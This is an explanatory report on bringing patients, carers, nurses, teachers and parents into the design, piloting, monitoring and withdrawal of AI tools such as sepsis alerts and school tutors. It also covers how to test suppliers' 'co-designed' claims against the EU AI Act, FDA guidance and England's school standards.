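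Nurses used Sepsis Watch throughout the six-month pilot, and Duke extended it to its two community hospitals in June 2019. Malone (2020), in *Duke’s Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED*, confirms that all three emergency departments had it. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model on 205,005 past visits to four emergency departments run by another organisation, Summa Health. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960, so the model performed well outside Duke.

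The evidence that the tool helped patients is weaker. HIMSS, the health technology association that certifies Duke's records system, reports in an undated account that sepsis deaths fell by 31% and false diagnoses by 62%. There was no comparison group, so deaths may have fallen for other reasons. Sendak and colleagues reported no patient outcomes. They planned to judge the tool mainly by whether patients got a standard set of tests and antibiotics within hours, but CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths* reports little evidence that this care saves lives.

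Nobody can say how much of Duke's success came from involving nurses in the design, because Duke also had a better model than Epic's first one, nurses assigned to use it and the support of senior managers. The two cases show that widespread use is a poor sign of quality, since the weaker alert reached hundreds of hospitals and the stronger one ran in three.

### What people say would help, and what changed behaviour

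Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 18 people working in cancer care and one AI developer. Most had no part in designing the tools their institutions bought, and several said the tools did not fully meet their needs. Radiologists at one institution resisted a tool that other institutions had accepted, because nobody had told them about it early on. Another institution tested a commercial product before buying it, but the product still produced too many false alarms in ordinary use.

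The interviewees wanted early involvement, examples from their own specialty, well-conducted studies and colleagues who would vouch for the tool. One thought clinicians should wait to join until a tool works at least "semi-decently". The researchers looked for people who knew AI, and most were already using, introducing or assessing it, so the group leaves out most of the clinicians who had lost interest.

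*Perceptions of, Barriers to, and Facilitators of the Use of AI* (Martínez-Martínez, Martínez-Alfonso and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies of primary care with 316 participants, including 131 doctors and 119 patients. Participants worried about losing empathy and trust and about who would control their data, but hoped AI would save time. Co-design was among the things that would help. The reviewers had only moderate confidence in their findings about what would help, and high confidence in the rest. They excluded studies that dealt only with clinical decision support, where researchers can most easily count how often clinicians act on advice.

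These studies record opinions. Fewer studies measure what people do, and those mostly point to removing steps and choosing the right recipient:

- Penda Health made its AI check automatic because clinicians often did not press the button for it.
- In the trial of two heart-failure alerts, only the one that let doctors order the drug on the same screen led to prescriptions.
- Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of an alert that called the rapid response team automatically. The team came more often and fewer patients died.
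- At two emergency departments, nurses who received a sepsis alert told the doctor in about 55% of cases. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after the alert's introduction, and that antibiotics came sooner when the nurse had passed the alert on.
- In a Johns Hopkins study, patients got antibiotics nearly two hours sooner when staff confirmed an alert within three hours, according to the AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*.

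The last three are observational, and staff may respond fastest to the patients who are most obviously ill. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* did not pool the results of studies of putting prediction models into practice because the studies vary so much. Involvement could still affect use. The more successful heart-failure alert was co-designed, and nurses are most likely to know that a button will go unpressed at the end of a shift. But involving nurses is unlikely to increase use much if the tool still leaves them with four extra clicks.

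Maximising use is also the wrong goal. A nurse who ignored most of the original Epic alerts, for example, would have lost little. *What Designing AI Taught Me About Why Psychiatrists Ignore It* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), a commentary by a psychiatry trainee who used to design software, describes a nurse with four deteriorating patients swiping away a risk dashboard without looking at it. The trainee argues that adoption rates show whether people used a tool, not whether it helped.

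### Before launch

Staff need to see how their work would change while they can still object. Ferguson and Ratto, design researchers at the University of Toronto, worked with a cancer hospital that wanted AI to help the nurses who assess patients by phone. Their team watched the nurses for two months, then drew storyboards of a working day. In one, the AI transcribed voicemails and drafted notes. In another, it handled the first contact with patients and nurses supervised. They report that arguments became shorter and more specific, though they give no figures on later use.

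The next step is silent running, in which the tool works on real data but nobody acts on its output. Duke did this for three months. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases 72 hours after each warning, and the team set the threshold so that one nurse would get at most four high-risk alerts an hour. The leaders were also told to contact the ward if a patient needed help at once. Every silent test needs a rule like that, because otherwise a team could see a patient deteriorating and not step in, to avoid affecting the results.

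The heart-failure hospital's software cannot converse with patients during a silent trial, but it can draft replies to the messages they already send the clinic while a nurse answers as usual. The main choice is how long to continue. If the clinic gets two urgent messages a week, a ten-week trial would include about 20, and even if the software caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Silent running is therefore good for finding broken connections, odd abbreviations and a badly set threshold, but the written test cases remain the better check on emergencies.

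### From pilot to ordinary use

Duke piloted Sepsis Watch in one emergency department, with one nurse using it on each shift. A pilot this small limits the damage from mistakes, but a before-and-after comparison at one site cannot separate the tool's effect from other changes. Duke rejected several ways of randomising patients, partly because the few trained nurses would have carried their new habits into the comparison group.

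A hospital with four heart-failure clinics could draw lots for the order in which they start using the tool, two months apart. The clinics still waiting would serve as a comparison, as the waiting classes did in the 19-university trial. Four clinics would give only a rough estimate of the tool's effect, but drawing lots is free, and letting the keenest clinic go first would make the tool look better than it is. At least one clinic should serve an area with poor phone reception, since P&P Care's network failure appeared only when its pilot moved outside Beijing.

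Nurses at Duke trained in person, practising on a test version filled with invented patients and then discussing who would do what. In the four weeks before launch, the project team spent nearly 12 hours a week building relationships between the rapid response nurses and the emergency doctors, who had rarely worked together. Cancer clinicians told Khumalo and Alaqra that their own training usually lasted an hour or two, and that some staff could not find the time to attend. The hospital should hold training during paid shifts and include patients and carers, who need to practise sending a message and reaching a nurse.

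Each task needs a named person on every shift. Duke's nurses handed over the tablet at the end of each 12-hour shift, so everyone knew who was watching. A committee of nurses, doctors and managers received weekly figures and approved every change.

Reporting a fault should take less time than working around it. Duke put a two-minute survey on the tablet and also took complaints at meetings and by email. One early complaint was that the rapid response nurse was ringing the nurse in charge of arrivals, who then had to pass the message on, so the team had the rapid response nurse ring the patient's bedside nurse instead. Patients could report a fault by texting one word, such as "WRONG", which would send the exchange to a person.

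The hospital should agree on a rule for withdrawal before launch, because stopping a tool gets harder every month it is in use. Wong and colleagues could not test the two Epic models silently side by side in their four health systems because care already depended on the alerts. One of the cancer clinicians said that people come to depend on an AI tool and miss it when it is gone. The patients, carers and staff from the design sessions can set the numerical limits for withdrawal.

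| Warning sign | Response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| A text about chest pain does not reach a nurse | Switch the tool off and phone everyone who texted that day | Any nurse on duty |
| For four weeks, fewer than one alert in ten needs action | Pause that type of alert and reset it | Heart-failure nurse lead |
| More than a third of patients stop replying within three months | Delay the next clinic's start and ring the people who stopped | Coordinator |
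| After a year, patients do no better than those still waiting | Withdraw the tool and spend the money on nurses' calls | Committee that includes patients and carers |

For the last row to work, one clinic would have to wait the full year. The hospital also needs to rehearse running without the tool, with a staffed phone line that patients already know about.

### When the underlying model changes

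A new model needs to be checked even when it is better than the old one. The second version of Epic's model improved on every measure, but each hospital still had to find its own alert threshold. A new language model might ask two questions where the old one asked one, reassure people more warmly, or write Spanish that older patients find too informal.

The four health systems switched to Epic's new model and then ran the old one silently for comparison. The heart-failure hospital can do this more safely by keeping the old model in service while the new one drafts replies that nobody sends. How much of its earlier work the hospital repeats should depend on what has changed.

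| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | The 80 test messages from the design sessions and the emergency cases |
| A new version of the model | All of that, plus two weeks of silent running, new alert thresholds, results by patient group, and a session in which users compare old and new replies |
| A new task or a new group of patients | All of that, plus a meeting about the problem, new test messages and a pilot |

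Testers should compare the models message by message, because two models with the same total can fail on different messages. If both models pass 57 of the 60 vague replies, the new one may have failed three that the old one passed, and one of those might be the carer's example about the ambulance.

The hospital also needs to measure the pharmacist's catch rate again. The earlier rate came from planted errors that the old model had made, and a newer model may make fewer but more plausible mistakes. If a second language model scores the replies, the hospital should not replace both models at the same time, or it will not know which one caused a change in the scores.

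Sendak and colleagues point out a problem with retraining a prediction model on recent records. If an alert prompts early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the record looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on such records could stop warning about the kind of patients its alerts had helped.

None of this is possible if the supplier changes the model without telling the hospital. The contract should fix the version, require perhaps 90 days' notice of a change, and let the hospital return to the old version if the new one fails.

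### Bringing users back

In the first year after launch, the hospital could involve six patients, four carers and four staff. Half of the patients and carers should come from the design sessions. The other half should be people who first encountered the tool after it was finished, including some who stopped using it, since they know best why they stopped. The table uses the same pay rates as the recruitment plan.

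| When | What happens | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Four patients or carers and two nurses read draft replies for two hours | 12 | $640 |
| Second week | The coordinator phones all ten patients and carers for half an hour each | 5 | $250 |
| Months 3, 6 and 12 | All 14 people meet for two hours to go through faults, results and the limits for withdrawal | 84 | $4,440 |
| When the model changes (once a year) | Six patients or carers and four staff compare old and new replies for two hours | 20 | $1,080 |
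| As needed | Spanish-speaking facilitator and interpreter | 12 | $900 |
| Meetings | Replacement care for four carers, including travel time | 36 | $1,080 |
| Meetings | Travel for ten people, three times | | $750 |
| All year | Coordinator | 60 | $2,700 |
| | Reserve of 10% | | $1,184 |
| **Total** | | **229** | **$13,024** |

That is about half the cost of involving people in the original design. A hospital with less money should cut the month 6 meeting before it cuts the phone calls, because the calls reach people who would never come to a meeting. Each meeting should start with the list of remarks from the design sessions, and the coordinator should report what the hospital did about each new complaint.

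### Watching for unequal results

A tool can work well on average but fail one group. Wong and colleagues compared the AUC of the second version of Epic's sepsis tool across age, sex, race and ethnicity. The AUC varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they found no other sign that the tool worked much better or worse for any group.

However, the audit counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the figures omit those cases, and both the doctors and the tool look fairer than they are. Small numbers also make the results uncertain. Michigan's data included only 32 Asian patients with sepsis. If the alert had caught 19 of them, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

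The heart-failure hospital can avoid the blind spot by starting from outcomes that are recorded whether or not anyone noticed a problem. Each month, a nurse lists every enrolled patient who needed emergency admission, reads their messages from the week before, and records whether they contained a warning sign and whether the tool passed it on. The hospital then compares the results by language, age and memory problems. It should also compare who declined to join and who stopped replying, because someone who never texts cannot appear in any measure of the tool's accuracy.

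Suppose 200 patients join, of whom 50 mainly speak Spanish. If 20% of the English speakers stopped replying, about 40% of the Spanish speakers would have to stop for the hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Waiting for statistical proof would therefore mean tolerating a large gap. The hospital would do better to read equal numbers of messages from each group every week and investigate after two similar complaints from Spanish speakers. While the team looks for the cause, a Spanish-speaking nurse can read all of that group's messages on the day they arrive.

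## Checking a claim that a tool was designed with its users

The heart-failure hospital ran its own design sessions, so it knows who took part and what they changed. Most hospitals, schools and parent groups get a finished tool and can rely only on the supplier's claim that it is "co-designed" or "human-centred". Suppliers can use either term for anything from one afternoon with a focus group to a year of joint decisions.

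### Tokenism and participation-washing

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks ways of involving citizens in US city programmes by how much power they gain. On the lowest two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to win people over or correct their attitudes. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism, because people may listen, speak or advise while officials keep the right to decide. Real power begins with partnership, where citizens can negotiate. For a school's AI tutor, the middle and upper rungs might look like this.

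| Rung | What happens |
|---|---|
| Informing | A letter tells parents that the tutor starts in September |
| Consultation | Parents fill in a survey, which the school may ignore |
| Placation | The head picks two parents for a committee and can overrule it |
| Partnership | The school needs the parents' group to agree before it extends the tutor to homework |
| Delegated power | Parents and teachers hold most seats on a committee that can cancel the contract |

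Tokenism wastes people's time and, as Arnstein argued, also lets officials claim that they considered every side when only some sides can benefit. Her article describes a French student poster that conjugates the verb "participate", starting with "I participate" and ending with "they profit".

Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, extended the criticism to AI, using the term "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each. People do unpaid work when a company trains a model on their data without asking, and a one-off focus group is consultation. Justice requires a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide whether and how to build a model.

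*Power to the People?* (2022) describes how large US corporations took up participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s to improve products and save time and money. They could achieve these aims without benefiting the people who took part. The paper also argues that people can participate only if they know they are participating. By that standard, a supplier that counts pupils' chat logs as involvement is describing data collection.

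The usual defence of limited consultation is that it is better than none. Delib's *Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation* argues that informing people is often essential, that some consultations have legal force, and that direct citizen control is sometimes the wrong method. Delib works in public engagement, so it has a stake in the argument, but Arnstein also accepted consultation as a legitimate step towards fuller participation. P&P Care also supports the defence, because its engineers learned of the network problem from patients whose only role was to test the chatbot.

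Consultation is worth having if people know beforehand what they can influence and the developers act on what they hear. It can be worse than no consultation if a supplier later uses it to silence critics, because a carer who objects then has to explain why "carers" apparently approved. Often the main fault is that the label is exaggerated. "Twelve nurses tried three versions, and we moved the alert" is a more modest claim than "co-designed with nurses", but much more useful.

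### Questions to ask, and the documents that answer them

A supplier that worked closely with users should already have most of these documents. It can remove names and keep its source code private.

| Question | Document that would answer it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | A list of participants by role, with numbers and how the team found them | Everyone came from the supplier's existing customers |
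| When? | Dates of the sessions, beside the dates when developers settled the tool's purpose and data | The first session came after the prototype |
| Did the project pay them? | The payment policy or a line in the budget | Only the professionals received money |
| What did they change? | A log that links each remark to a change | Every change concerns wording or colours |
| What did the developers refuse, and why? | The same log, with refusals and reasons | There are no refusals |
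| Who owns the result? | Participants' consent forms and the customer's contract | The supplier may train models on participants' material without asking |
| Who can stop the tool? | The contract's exit terms and the rules of any oversight committee | Only the supplier can, or nobody can before the contract ends |

The log of refused requests is the hardest document to fake. Any serious project turns some requests down, because participants disagree with each other and budgets run out. A supplier with no refusals to show either kept no record or asked people about very little. The dates show whether participants could still have changed the tool's purpose, as the heart-failure patients wanted to.

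Buyers should also ask who ran the sessions. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) studies these "brokers", who work between developers and participants and have to manage the difference in power between them. A facilitator employed by the supplier may still do this well, but participants may find it harder to tell that person the product is a bad idea.

A parent group with only ten minutes at a school meeting could ask the developer what it dropped because a parent or pupil objected, and who can switch the tool off. The group could then ask to speak to someone who attended a design session, since it will often learn more from a short phone call with one participant than from the brochure.

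### The questions applied to Colleague AI

More public information is available about the pilot of Colleague AI, a classroom platform, than about most school products. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues' account of the pilot supports these answers.

| Question | What the record shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | Twenty-five teachers joined and 21 continued. More than 600 pupils used the tool, but the account gives parents no part in the design | Good for teachers, poor for families |
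| When? | Teachers tried four features that the company had already chosen | Too late to choose the product, early enough to improve it |
| Did the project pay them? | Yes, for 5 to 10 hours a week | Good |
| What did they change? | The discussion partner's name, the tutor's instructions, and the suggested next steps after each reply | Good, and a school can check the changes in the product |
| What did the developers refuse, and why? | Teachers asked for shorter replies and a switch between "coach" and "explain", which the account lists as requests | Unanswered, so ask what happened to them |
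| Who owns the result? | The platform is commercial | Read the contract to see who owns the instructions that teachers write |
| Who can stop the tool? | Teachers could refuse a feature, and three did. The company decided what to change in the software | Teachers controlled their lessons but not the product |

"Revised with teachers" would be a fair description, but "co-designed with schools" would mislead parents, who might assume that families had been consulted. The verdict also covers only the claim about design, so a tool could pass on every line and still teach children nothing.

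Suppliers' own descriptions usually give a buyer less information. Urquhart, in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*, writes that Oak, which provides teaching materials in England, developed and refined its lesson assistant Aila "in response to real classroom feedback". Feedback is consultation unless the teachers also made some of the decisions. A school considering Aila could ask Oak for the log.

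### What the rules require

Suppliers sometimes answer a question about co-design by citing a law or standard. Most of these rules concern the safety of a finished product or human oversight while it runs, and a supplier can meet them without giving users any say in the design.

The EU's AI Act illustrates the difference, because its first article promotes "human-centric" AI but its binding duties mostly concern oversight. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. Under Article 14, suppliers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to do this. Except in some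 uses of biometric identification, nobody has to approve each output, so a tool that runs by itself can comply if somebody can monitor and stop it.

The duties to involve people are much weaker. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. They must list who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and how to complain, but need not speak to the people affected. Under the European Commission's *Recital 96*, an explanatory passage, organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups. Article 95 of the act lists participation in design as a possible subject for voluntary codes.

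The act gives staff slightly more, because employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Informing is the lowest of Arnstein's three tokenistic rungs. But the act also lets countries and collective agreements protect workers better, so a nurses' union could bargain for a say in design, as the Norwegian metalworkers did in the 1970s.

The rights assessment survived the 2026 amendment after campaigners fought to keep it. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, warns that organisations may now narrow it to privacy, because they can refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating it. ECNL, a legal charity that had recommended cross-references, is less worried. Its *AI Omnibus* points out that organisations must still assess the other rights. For a parent group, the practical difficulty is that data protection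 assessments are not usually public. *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a version of the rights assessment in which affected people take part, and a school could voluntarily adopt something similar.

Much of this does not apply yet. The duties for the act's list of sensitive uses start on 2 December 2027. In education, the list includes AI that evaluates learning or uses the results to steer it, so it probably covers a tutor that marks work and chooses the next lesson, but not one that only answers questions. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The rights assessment applies to these devices only if they also have a use on the list, such as sorting emergency patients.

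The AI Act's duties for medical devices may shrink further. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which requirements it will relax for products whose own safety rules are equally protective. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) also reports a Commission proposal to move medical devices to a part of the act where few of its articles apply. The July text keeps them in the stricter part. A hospital that wants an override button and trained overseers should therefore require them in the contract now.

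The European rules on medical devices, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, require a device to be suitable for its purpose in normal use and safe for patients and users. Manufacturers must also reduce the risk of mistakes in use and consider the knowledge and training of the intended users. They can meet these usability requirements by studying users and testing the device with them, without sharing any decisions with them.

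The American approach is similar, although the FDA's usability guidance only makes recommendations. The FDA revised its main document in August 2026. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA updates landmark human factors guidance*, the agency still expects manufacturers to test a device with representative users from each distinct group. If patients, carers and nurses all operate a device, testing it with nurses alone is not enough.

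Buyers should not assume that the FDA has seen such a test. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a briefing on rules in use since 1 August, sorts applications into three categories:

- a short summary, if a change does not affect how people use the device
- a reasoned explanation of why the FDA does not need new test results
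- a full report with user testing

In the FDA's examples, software that detects lesions in the gut needs only a summary if the maker improves the algorithm without changing the screens. An implanted drug pump needs the full report if its control unit changes from a simple display to a touchscreen. Much of what people use in a chatbot is its replies. Research Collective's *Revised human factors guidance* notes that the FDA's examples of a user interface now include the logic of the device, so a supplier that changes the language model would struggle to argue that the interface is the same. The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep usability records even when they do not submit them, and a hospital can ask to see those records.

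Among the voluntary standards, *FUTURE-AI* (2025) comes closest to asking for co-design. It is a guideline for medical AI that 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on over two years. Its 30 recommendations cover a tool's whole life, from design to use, and the guideline stresses collaboration among the groups with a stake in the tool. A supplier that cites it is promising to follow a process, so the questions above apply, as they do to a supplier that cites ISO 9241-210.

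Schools in England can cite a stronger document, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated on 19 January, which sets out what the government expects of AI products in education. Suppliers of tools for children should test them with a diverse range of realistic users, including children, and test each new model before release. For many tools that pupils use, suppliers should also regularly consult educators, child safety experts and psychologists, and publish records of expert oversight. Every product needs a formal complaints process, and suppliers should support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence", a line schools can quote when they ask for the documents.

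Under these standards, software should also alert school staff to harmful content and possible safeguarding problems, and tell teachers how often pupils get it to do their thinking for them. It should not give full solutions by default, a restriction that probably protected the Turkish students. The standards do not require teachers to approve each reply. The standards on testing and regular expert engagement do not mention parents.

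| Rule or guidance | Involving people in design | Human oversight in use | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Voluntary | Required for high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU medical device rules | Manufacturers must design for the intended users | No general duty | Binding now |
| FDA usability guidance | Testing with representative users | Outside its main scope | Recommendations |
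| FUTURE-AI | Collaboration throughout | Recommended | Voluntary |
| England's school standards | Testing with children and regular contact with educators and experts | Alerts and reports to staff | Official expectations |

State laws on AI therapy, such as the Illinois ban, also regulate use and not design.

### Where commercial interest comes in

Suppliers' staff often help study their own products, as at Colleague AI and Limbic. This does not make a study wrong, and Limbic's researchers did publish a disappointing result. But buyers should ask who chose the main outcome, whether they chose it before seeing the data, and whether anyone without a financial interest has repeated the study.

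Suppliers also help write the standards they later say they meet. Teachmate (2026) reports that its chief executive and technology chief helped the Department for Education develop and refine the school standards, and sets out how its own product meets each one. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* gives schools strong and weak answers to look for on each of the 13 standards, using its own AI mathematics tutor as the example. The government had good reason to consult developers, who know what is technically possible. It also consulted pupils, and more than 1,000 took part in school discussions, according to the slides in *Generative AI in Education* (2026). The questions in Third Space Learning's guide are useful, but a school should put them to every supplier, including Third Space Learning, and try each product.

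Claims about closed products are harder to check. Under the AI Act, suppliers must keep a technical file for ten years, but it is for the authorities, not customers. Customers receive the instructions for use, which must state the tested accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and, when appropriate, results for particular groups of people. European buyers can ask for these instructions before the duty to provide them takes effect. Suppliers can reasonably withhold source code as a trade secret, but not the number of patients who attended a workshop.

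The promised saving may be the most important figure to check, because it can depend on removing the people who were supposed to oversee the tool. Suppose nurses at a clinic answer 10,000 routine messages a year and spend four minutes on each. At $60 an hour, their time costs $40,000. A supplier offers to draft the replies for $30,000 a year and promises a saving of $10,000, which assumes that nobody checks the drafts. If a nurse spends a minute and a half checking each one, the checks cost $15,000 and the clinic loses $5,000 a year.

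The clinic should ask the supplier to redo the calculation with the checks included, and ask the nurses how long a proper check takes. Schools can do the same for tutors and teaching assistants. In January 2026 the education minister Olivia Bailey told Parliament that government policy is for AI to "enhance not replace high quality teaching" (Parallel Parliament, *Schools*, 2026). If a supplier's figures depend on having fewer staff, the school should ask whether the teachers and parents who took part in the design knew that.
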